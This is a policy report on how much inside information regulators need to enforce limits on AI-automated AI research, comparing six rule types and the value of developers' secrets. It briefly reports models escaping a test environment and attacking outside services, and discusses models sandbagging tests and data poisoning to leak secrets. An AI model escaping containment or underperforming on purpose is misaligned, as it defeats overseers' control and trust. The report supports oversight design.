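# How much technical detail regulators need to detect AI-automated AI research

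## Automated AI research and the information at stake

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building or improving AI systems, with little or no human direction of each step. Most of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies with some of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies run internal agents, which are AI systems that work for the developer itself and take actions such as writing code or launching experiments. Several proposals would ban or limit automated AI research. Enforcing such a rule requires finding out what happened inside a company, and some of that information is highly valuable to the company's rivals.

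### The work, step by step

The usual breakdown of AI research comes from *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which sorted the work into six kinds of task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) drew on it for a shorter list of four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In practice the stages form a loop, since one experiment's results suggest the next.

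A research idea can be as small as checking whether a model would reason better if it saw more mathematics in training. Testing an idea takes compute, the processing work of AI chips, which developers count in operations or chip-hours, so researchers also have to decide which ideas to test first. AI agents can now help propose and rank ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. In a test closer to daily work, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether its model, Claude, could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Picking the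 next step in a session is still a narrower skill than deciding which problems a team should work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) places that decision at the most senior level of its own staff's work.

Designing an experiment means turning the idea into code and data. Agents write and debug the code and produce training material. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, which are simulated tasks for training future models. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), notes that this was far more than the employee could have made alone.

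Running a small experiment may only require starting the program. For a large one, someone has to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in when a run goes wrong. An agent can launch the job, watch it and restart it after a crash, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems handle problems in the largest training runs. Agents also chart the results and look for patterns across runs. Models grade the output of other models at a scale no human staff could match.

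A single AI agent can carry out the full research cycle of proposing hypotheses, testing them and trying again. In one Anthropic test, agents did this on an open problem in AI safety and recovered 97% of the performance that the test measured, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The problem came with a score to improve, which much research lacks.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) gives the best current figure for how much of a developer's real research work AI does. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% in the spring, and ran none of it with full autonomy. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家,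 2026). Anthropic took the measurement itself, using Claude models as graders.

### Why anyone wants to limit it

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, said the letter gave no specific justification for its claims. Arguments for those claims exist elsewhere, and Toner and colleagues reduce them to two.

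One worry about automated AI research is that it will be hard to oversee. Researchers already struggle to understand everything their models produce. If agents do more of the research, they will generate more work for people to check in less time, and competition will discourage anyone from pausing to check it. A flaw in a model that helps build its successor could then pass into the successor unnoticed. Another worry is that if automation speeds up AI progress, governments, security staff and the public will have less time to prepare for each new capability. IFP also worries that a company might gain power by keeping its strongest models for itself and drawing far ahead of everyone outside.

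Some evidence supports the fear of losing control of AI. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. The incident shows a developer failing to contain models on its own machines, but not how much worse automated research would make such failures. IFP concedes that existing evidence makes the risks hard to evaluate. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and a slowdown would delay whatever medical and economic benefits better AI brings.

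Even people who favour a limit have not settled where to draw it. In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear.

Experts also disagree about how far automation will go. The July 2025 workshop, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University hosted, brought together people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues traced much of the dispute to different pictures of how research works:

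- **Explosion.** AI takes over a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and the gain in productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over a growing share here too, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** The name comes from a rule in computing: speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less once the remaining parts set the pace. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, and overall progress still waits for the tasks that only people can do.
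- **Expanding pie.** Research may move very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, and so remain central.

New data may not settle which of these pictures is right, because each camp can explain away the other's findings. For example, Anthropic has reported that human code review has become the bottleneck in its work, according to The Decoder (2026). Someone who believes in the Amdahl picture will see this as confirmation, while someone who expects an explosion will answer that agents are about to take over the reviewing as well. Measurements of overall progress also conflicted in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed capabilities on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

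Forecasters are similarly divided. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported forecasts of how much faster AI progress might become than in an earlier reference period. The experts thought progress would more likely than not become three times as fast if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some of the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were much more sceptical even under that condition.

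The workshop participants came close to agreeing that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. Toner and colleagues add that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it. A government that wants earlier warning therefore needs information from inside the company.

### What developers keep secret

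The most sensitive part of that information is algorithmic know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Three forms of it recur in this report, and a hypothetical developer can illustrate them all.

A **data mix** is the selection and proportions of the material a developer trains a model on. Suppose a developer uses 50% web pages, 30% computer code, 13% mathematics and 7% books. (A real mix would have many more components.) The developer may have needed dozens of trial runs to learn that 13% mathematics works better than 5% or 19%. That figure is short enough to remember, and a rival who reads it can skip the trials.

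A **training recipe** is the set of methods, settings and order of steps a developer uses to train a model. Our developer trains its model on short texts first and switches to long ones for the last tenth of the run. When it switches, it also starts making smaller adjustments to the model. Afterwards, it has the model practise on programming problems that get harder as the model improves. Outsiders cannot easily work out this sequence from the finished product. A mistake in the recipe can spoil a very expensive run, so a list of what failed may be nearly as useful to a rival as the recipe itself.

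An **agent scaffold** is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can work as an agent. The invented scaffold includes a notebook file where the agent records failed experiments, a command for launching jobs on up to 64 chips, and an instruction to have a second copy of the model criticise each plan. The same model can perform quite differently in different scaffolds. The main reason to guard a scaffold's design is that a competitor could copy it and use it with its own model without training anything.

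Companies treat such details as valuable. Toner and colleagues note that how a developer builds its models into its research could affect its competitive advantage. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, then used its right to redact information before others could read it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outside readers cannot test that explanation because they cannot see what Anthropic removed.

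### One experiment, described twice

How much of this know-how an inspector would see depends on the kind of record. Suppose that one night an internal agent at the invented developer tests how much mathematics to put in the data mix. The company's ledger might hold this line:

| Start | Compute | Purpose | Started by | Autonomy level | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October, 02:10 | 416 chip-hours (64 chips for 6.5 hours) | Data research | Internal agent | May launch runs under 500 chip-hours without review | Standing permission from team lead, 1 October |

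This is a coarse record, which shows how much work was done, by whom and with whose permission, but leaves out the technical content. The autonomy level defines which actions an AI system may take without a person's review or approval. The last column comes from an approval log, which records who authorised an action and when. Adding up the compute column over a month would give the developer's compute allocation, which is how it divides compute among training, experiments, internal agents and customers.

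The full log of the same night runs to hundreds of pages. It opens with the scaffold's standing instructions and the request that started the agent. The agent reads the notes on earlier runs and suspects that the current share of mathematics in the training data, 5%, is too low. It rewrites part of the program that feeds data to the model, and the log contains every line of the new code. It then trains eight small models, on 8 chips each, raising the share of mathematics in steps from 5% to 19%. Two of the runs crash, and the agent finds the bug and restarts them. In the table of results, the error rate falls until the share reaches 13% and then rises. The agent ends with a memo recommending 13% for the next large model.

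That record is detailed and shows technical content such as code, experiment results and full agent logs. The company would not have to produce it specially for an inspector. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave extensive logs and other intermediate output as they work, which makes their work easier to audit than equivalent human work.

An inspector can learn from the ledger line that an AI system started a moderate-sized run in the middle of the night, and that nobody approved that particular run. The inspector can't tell from the line whether the agent came up with the question itself or a researcher had typed it in the evening before. Under some definitions, that difference determines whether the run counts as automated research. The opening of the log would show which happened, but the same file also contains the 13%, the training settings and the scaffold's instructions,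 which the company most wants to keep secret.

### Who might read the record

Whether that matters depends on who reads the file. The regulator's staff might read it, or an evaluator hired to examine the company for them. A rival company would like to read it because it could use the contents directly. A foreign state might want the contents for its own developers, but would have to steal them or recruit someone with access. The public has an interest in knowing whether a dangerous practice is going on, but few people have any use for technical details such as the best share of mathematics in a data mix.

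A company can give a record to one of these readers without giving it to all of them. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, while the public received a version with passages removed. Anthropic went further in September 2026, announcing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff. Both arrangements depend on the company's consent. For government, Toner and colleagues describe an option in which officials receive detailed, sensitive information and the public receives a more general report. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals.

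Sharing a file confidentially still carries risk, because each additional reader might leak it or have it stolen. A regulator therefore has reason to ask for no more than the job requires, which depends on whether an inspector needs the ledger line or the full log.

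## What an inspector must prove under each kind of rule

What an inspector must prove depends on the wording of the rule. If a law forbids anyone to start a large training run without a signature, an inspector can compare a list of runs with a list of signatures. If a law requires staff to understand the research their agents produce, someone has to question the staff about that research, because a list can't show whether they understand it.

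Most proposals don't specify how a rule would be worded. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for tools to pace automated AI research without choosing a form of rule, and IFP noted that many measures would fit their request. Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means". The more detailed proposals point to six forms of rule, though a law might combine several.

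None of the six appears to be law in the United States as of early December 2026. Several states have passed transparency laws, which require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A duty to publish a safety plan does not by itself limit what agents may do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws his company supported.

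A law's key terms can stay unsettled for years after it passes. Commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still has no settled definition of a "critical" incident that a company must report.

### A person must direct the research

The broadest rule would ban AI-led research that no human directs. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, comes close to proposing this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe. He gives no test for when a company has exceeded that limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one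 end, models write code for filtering data, which AI companies have let them do for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow.

Whether a violation occurred depends on whether a person set the direction of the work. In the hypothetical developer's overnight experiment on the share of mathematics in its training data, a researcher might have typed "find out whether 5% mathematics is too low". She might instead have typed "improve the data mix" and left the agent to choose mathematics, or another agent might have started the job without a human request. The ledger line would be identical in all three cases, so an inspector could not use it to tell them apart.

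With two more columns, for who wrote the original instruction and when, an inspector could identify the case in which no human was involved. To tell the other cases apart, the inspector has to read the instruction, which reveals much less than the full log. It shows that the company was testing mathematics but not that 13% worked best. The inspector still needs enough research experience to judge whether the instruction left the important choice to the agent. Counting human interventions doesn't help much, because clicking "continue" eleven times produces the same count as changing the experiment eleven times.

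The 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "led" in August 2026 would be legal if a high-level request counts as direction, but all of it might break the rule if such a request doesn't count.

### A person must approve named acts

A narrower rule would list particular acts, such as starting a training run above a certain size or giving an agent wider permissions, and require a person to approve each one. International scientists asked for something like this in 2024 when they called for "explicit human approval" of AI self-improvement. Amodei's plan would instead require a company to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

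Under a rule that requires prior approval, the inspector must establish whether an authorised person approved the act before it began. The inspector can do this by comparing the approval log with the start times and sizes of the runs. This requires some knowledge of who holds authority in the company and what counts as one run, but none of data mixes or training recipes.

The rule's definitions can still make it ineffective. The hypothetical agent used 416 chip-hours under a standing permission for anything below 500. If it did this every night for 30 nights, it would use 12,480 chip-hours without anyone reviewing a run. The law would have to specify whether standing permission counts as approval and whether a series of related runs counts as one.

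An inspector will find it harder to tell whether an approval was meaningful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Timestamps reveal the worst cases, since a manager who approved sixty runs in two minutes cannot have read the plans. But a manager who waited an hour before each approval may not have read them either, so the log cannot prove that an approval was meaningful.

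### A cap on compute for internal agents

Under a cap, an inspector must measure a quantity instead of establishing who was in charge. The cap that targets automated research most directly would limit the chip-hours that internal agents may use. Most published proposals limit a developer's total research compute, including the agents' share. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Eli Lifland and three co-authors suggest that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below it, plus a limit on single training runs as a backstop against evasion.

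Under a cap on "agent compute", an inspector must prove how much of it the company used in total. A monthly statement of compute allocation is enough to show this, provided the company has labelled its jobs honestly. Someone with a background in computing operations could read the statement without knowing what the experiments were about. The law would need to define which compute counts as the agent's. Training the eight small models took 416 chip-hours, and running the agent that planned the work might have taken another four, so the total could be either 4 chip-hours or 420, depending on the definition.

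Categories based on purpose are harder to check. Lifland and his co-authors expect regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. They would therefore require companies to publish the results of all work done under the safety allocation and, by default, the code. An auditor would then mainly check that the company had published the work, and a company that included capability research in the allocation would reveal it to competitors. But researchers might keep the company's best methods out of safety experiments to avoid exposing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with an allocation of about 5% and allow exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture. The auditors who ruled on further exceptions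 would see the full records.

The 70% share for customers also has a loophole. A developer could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data and then buy the data back. The compute would count as serving customers even though it was used for research. The paper's proposed fix is for developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. To check that they comply, an inspector would have to find out where the training data came from. So enforcing a rule about quantities of compute can still require examining the data mix, which is one of the company's main secrets.

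Technical verification might eventually do part of the inspector's work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes research on how to prove claims about AI development, for example that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. Such proof would answer the question about quantity, but it would not show what an agent running on those chips was working on.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

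Under a waiting period, a developer could not use a new model to improve later ones until a set time had passed. Amodei's plan would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait; in August he and his co-authors had suggested nine months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and investor pressure.

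In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) point out that agents would continue research during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days. This estimate comes from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, so it depends on that model's assumptions.

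Because older models stay in use, an inspector needs to know which model did each job, and the ledger line doesn't record that. Suppose the invented developer finished training a new model on 3 October and the overnight experiment ran eleven days later, on 14 October. The company broke a 14-day rule if the agent was running on the new model, but not if it was running on the old one. A record of the model version used for each job and that model's training date would show whether the company broke the rule, without revealing how it built the model.

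Besides the dates, an inspector must check what the model was used for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars its use in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An inspector can check the first condition with test scores, but the second depends on the purpose of the research. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. The ledger gives the purpose of the overnight run as "data research", which could describe either an attempt to make the model better at mathematics or an attempt to remove instructions for making weapons from the training data. An inspector would have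 to look at the experiment to know which it was.

The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, but thinks this is feasible with practice. It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Without exemptions, a log of which teams had access to the new model, and from what date, would almost be enough.

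### A limit on acceleration

IFP's version of a "pace" rule is conditional, rather than a limit on speed itself. Government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. IFP mentions activity "above a certain speed" as one possible threshold, but does not say what that speed is.

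To prove that a developer broke a speed limit on AI progress, an inspector needs a measure of progress and a reference period to compare it with. Dated test scores could provide both. They show what a model can do but reveal very little about how the developer achieved it, so inspectors might need access to fewer secrets than one would expect. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments learn to measure capabilities with a single index, based partly on private tests, and that auditors see the results for unreleased models.

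Proving an acceleration from scores takes time, though. Suppose the developer gained 12 points a year on an index in the reference period, or 3 a quarter, and now gains 6 a quarter. If each score could be off by 2 points in either direction, the true gain for the quarter could be anything from 2 to 10, and the inspector could not rule out a slowdown. After a full year over the limit, the developer's measured gain would be 24 points and its true gain between 20 and 28, which would establish an acceleration of roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times.

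A company might also train its models to underperform on the tests. Lifland and his co-authors think auditors could detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and by using AI to search all of the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. For that search, auditors would need the detailed records that test scores seemed to make unnecessary.

An inspector needs even more detail if the limit applies only to acceleration that AI causes, since progress might have doubled because the company bought more chips. To separate the causes, the inspector would have to find out how much the new data mix improved the model and how long people would have taken to find it without the agent. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is a claim about acceleration that AI causes.

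### Staff must understand the research

The last kind of rule concerns what people know. Bodkin and his co-authors propose testing this knowledge with a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. They would start with voluntary pilots, and regulators would later make the audits compulsory.

The audit starts with a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. This could be a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of agent runs. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a fall in the time people spend reviewing code. They study the code, the experimental design, the results and the history of decisions before they tell the team anything. Then they call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

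The people who directed the work and accepted its results are examined, however much of it AI did. They answer questions as a group in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the contribution.

For the mathematics experiment, an auditor might ask why the agent tried shares from 5% to 19%, what made two of the runs crash, and whether eight small models are a good guide to a large one. The standard varies with the topic:

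- **Deep understanding** covers the design, the behaviour of the code and the process the team followed. At least one person present must be able to answer each question adequately.
- **Familiarity** is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results. Someone must show that the team gave them proper consideration.
- **Limited understanding** is acceptable for the inner workings of the model, which nobody in the industry can fully explain.

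A team passes if it meets these standards in every area the auditors examine. Poor scientific judgement is not a reason to fail it. A gap in a less important area, or one left by a colleague who has resigned, can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. A single critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers on an important part of the work, can be enough to fail the team. After a failure, the company must withhold any system that depends on the contribution, even from internal use, until the team has fixed the problems. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

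Auditors could check a random sample of contributions instead of examining them all. If a share *p* of contributions would fail and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the failures are independent. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would have to rely more on warning signs.

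No frontier developer has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues argue for it using data on code review in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had left on code changes in early 2024. The figure for changes with no detected AI use was 46%, so comments also fell where AI had not visibly helped to write the code. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but they are weak evidence about what anyone understood, and open-source projects may not resemble frontier developers. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would take two auditors about three months and cover at least 22 contributions. If it found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work or that the examination was too easy. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a pilot could not distinguish between the two.

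This rule requires the most access of the six. Auditors would need as much expertise as the people they question, and a long stay inside the company with access to its source code and internal training materials. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. The regulator could receive only the grade, which reveals no technical secrets, but the auditor would have to see the 13% and how the agent found it to assign that grade.

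The closest existing law may be Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. It covers the oversight of a working system, not a team's understanding of its own experiments. Bodkin and his co-authors add that the Act does not specify well how much understanding is enough.

### Where who, what and when are enough

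The rules divide only partly into those an inspector can check from records of who did what and when alone (direction, approval, compute and waiting) and those that require seeing the research itself (acceleration and understanding).

| Rule | Fact that decides a violation | Least revealing record that could prove it | Knowledge needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human direction | Whether a person gave the work its direction | Author, time and text of the starting instruction | Enough research experience to see which choices the agent made |
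| Human approval | Whether an authorised person approved the act before it began | Approval log, with start times and run sizes | Lines of authority; what counts as one run |
| Cap on agent compute | Total chip-hours in the period | Monthly compute allocation | Computing operations |
| Waiting period | Whether a new model did capability research too early | Training dates, with the model version and purpose of each job; the experiment itself if the purpose is in doubt | Model versions; how to recognise capability research |
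| Limit on acceleration | Speed of progress against the reference period | Dated test scores; experiment results too if the cause matters | Testing and statistics; research expertise to trace causes |
| Staff understanding | Whether those responsible can explain the work | The research itself and their answers about it | Expertise equal to theirs |

Approval rules and compute caps fit the expectation best. Waiting periods fit it when inspectors only have to check dates, but if the law exempts safety work, someone must also judge what an experiment was for. Rules requiring human direction fit it badly, because a coarse record can show that a person was present but not that the person decided anything. Rules on acceleration depart from it in the other direction, because test scores can show a change of speed without exposing a training recipe.

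A legislator can therefore reduce how much secret information an inspector needs by leaving purpose and the quality of human involvement out of the law, though this makes the rule blunter. For example, a nine-month wait with no exemptions would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's 14 days, but it would also keep the newest model out of safety research for nine months.

A rule that is easy to check may miss the danger that prompted it. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and his co-authors cite, one warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the fear of an intelligence explosion. Under a compute cap, for example, if agents found a way to do the same research with a tenth of the chips, the developer could do ten times as much research and every monthly statement would still show compute use within the cap.

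## What a rival could gain from each kind of secret

Rules on human direction, acceleration and staff understanding can all expose algorithmic know-how to inspectors, and some of it would do far more harm than the rest if a rival obtained it.

### Why ideas are hard to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, sets out a framework for protecting this kind of know-how. It defines "algorithmic insights" as knowledge that is new and materially improves AI systems, and excludes trained models, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

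A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but has to train a model with a stolen technique before gaining anything from it. The technique can then improve every later model too. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A company that had obtained this method before its publication could have made each of its own models more useful from then on.

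Ideas are also harder to protect than a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Participants in RAND's study said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through a conversation at a party. The study found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

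Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which know-how could leave a company. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of model weights and added six:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place

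Most of the six entries on the list would be useless for stealing a file of several terabytes, but a photograph of a whiteboard can be enough to steal an idea. The list has no entry for regulators or auditors, and the closest is "vendors with access to information".

The framework has five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. It is also where staff start to notice the restrictions, such as a ban on using their own devices for research. Level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with around 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. Level 5 researchers could not work remotely, would face limits on travel and might have to live on site.

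These judgments come from a small workshop of twenty experts in May 2025, half of them attending in person, and from RAND's individual interviews with eight experts. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker and how well the defences would work, and RAND adjusted its levels where the two didn't match. Participants consistently ranked human channels, including recruited insiders and careless talk at conferences, as the top concern. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee or an exposed password. Only one of the twenty was an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets get out than what they are worth. RAND did not try to estimate the value of a theft.

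### Five kinds of secret compared

Four questions help to fill that gap. The answers below are rough judgments, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Secret | Can someone tell it in a sentence? | Would it work at another company? | How soon would others find it anyway? | Does using it take scarce compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Yes, the main proportions | Partly, if the rival has similar data | After enough trial runs | Yes, to train a model |
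| Training recipe | The main idea, but not the full pipeline | Often, after adjustment | Roughly five to nine months for recent major advances | Yes, a lot |
| Agent scaffold | Single tricks, but not the full code | Yes, with little change | Quickly; simple public designs do about as well | Very little |
| Failed experiments | Each one, but not the whole list | Often, though some fail for local reasons | Perhaps never as a full list | No, it saves compute |
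| Research plans | Yes | Yes, as a direction to try | By the time the product comes out, in many cases | Yes, to carry them out |

The hypothetical developer's 13% figure would be easy to pass on, but it applies to that developer's particular collection of mathematics. A rival with worse material might need a different share, though it would at least have a starting point. Methods for improving data may be more valuable than the proportions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks that better data may account for most of the recent gains in training efficiency.

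A training recipe can also be short. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that algorithmic secrets are often only a few sentences long, perhaps just one. The code for a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines and is much harder to take out of a building, but a rival with good engineers may need only the main idea.

Rivals have been finding such ideas quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models, which anyone can download, took to match the leading closed ones. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, an open model took 8.5 months to reach the same score. For the models that began the current era of agents, open models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's and 6 months to match OpenAI's. These times include building and training the new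 model, so the followers must have understood the main idea earlier. The open models' scores may also overstate their ability, since developers can train specifically for public tests.

A rival with the recipe might still not get the same results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that one company can train two models whose compute efficiency differs by a factor of more than 40. Some of that gap reflects models built for different purposes. But if a company can't reliably repeat its own best work, a rival with its recipe will probably struggle to do so too.

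In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, exposing the agent's scaffold. The leak contained around 500,000 lines (Nolan, 2026), and people had copied the project more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed it, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The scaffold may not have helped them much, though. A month earlier, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) had found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex beat METR's default scaffolds at completing long tasks. One of those defaults just has the agent take an action, look at the result and repeat.

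That test covered two models and measured only the length of tasks they could complete. Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's commercial success to how well its model and scaffold work together. A scaffold built for a company's own research might also be worth more than one it sells to customers, or it might depend so heavily on internal systems that nobody else could use it.

A list of failed experiments could spare a rival from repeating them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on them than on final training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final run of one well-known model cost $5.6 million, but that figure left out all earlier research and trials. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well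 over $500 million. A list of failures would therefore help most where chips are scarce. It is also hard to get by other means, because a rival can learn little from a finished model about what its makers tried and dropped. Full agent logs would record many of these failures, as in the invented overnight experiment, where the log includes all eight shares of mathematics and not only the one that did best.

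A research plan is valuable for a shorter time. Once one company shows that something works, others try to copy it, and a leaked plan lets them start sooner. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A rival who had learned what OpenAI had done as soon as training ended could have gained about seven months. The same information would have been worth much less on release day.

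A leak of unreleased training recipes or records of failed experiments would probably harm the owner most, followed by a leak of data mixes. Research plans could rank anywhere, depending on how close the work is to release. A leak of scaffolds seems likely to do the least harm.

### Turning a secret into months

One way to put a number on a secret is to ask how long the field would normally take to make the same gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a trick saves a share *s* of the compute, then:

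months gained = halving time × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

Suppose that raising the share of mathematics in its training data from 5% to 13% lets the invented developer reach the same performance with 20% less compute. The base-2 logarithm of 1/0.8 is about 0.32, so the saving equals about 0.32 of a halving. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a rival who learns the new share gains about 2.6 months.

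The eight-month figure is old, and newer estimates vary widely. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months, and the same trick is worth only 1.2 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of tasks that AI can complete. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6-fold when holding data and model size fixed. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looked at how fast later models reach a level that others have already reached.

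| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Value of a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 17.7 months | 5.7 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | About 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.6 months |
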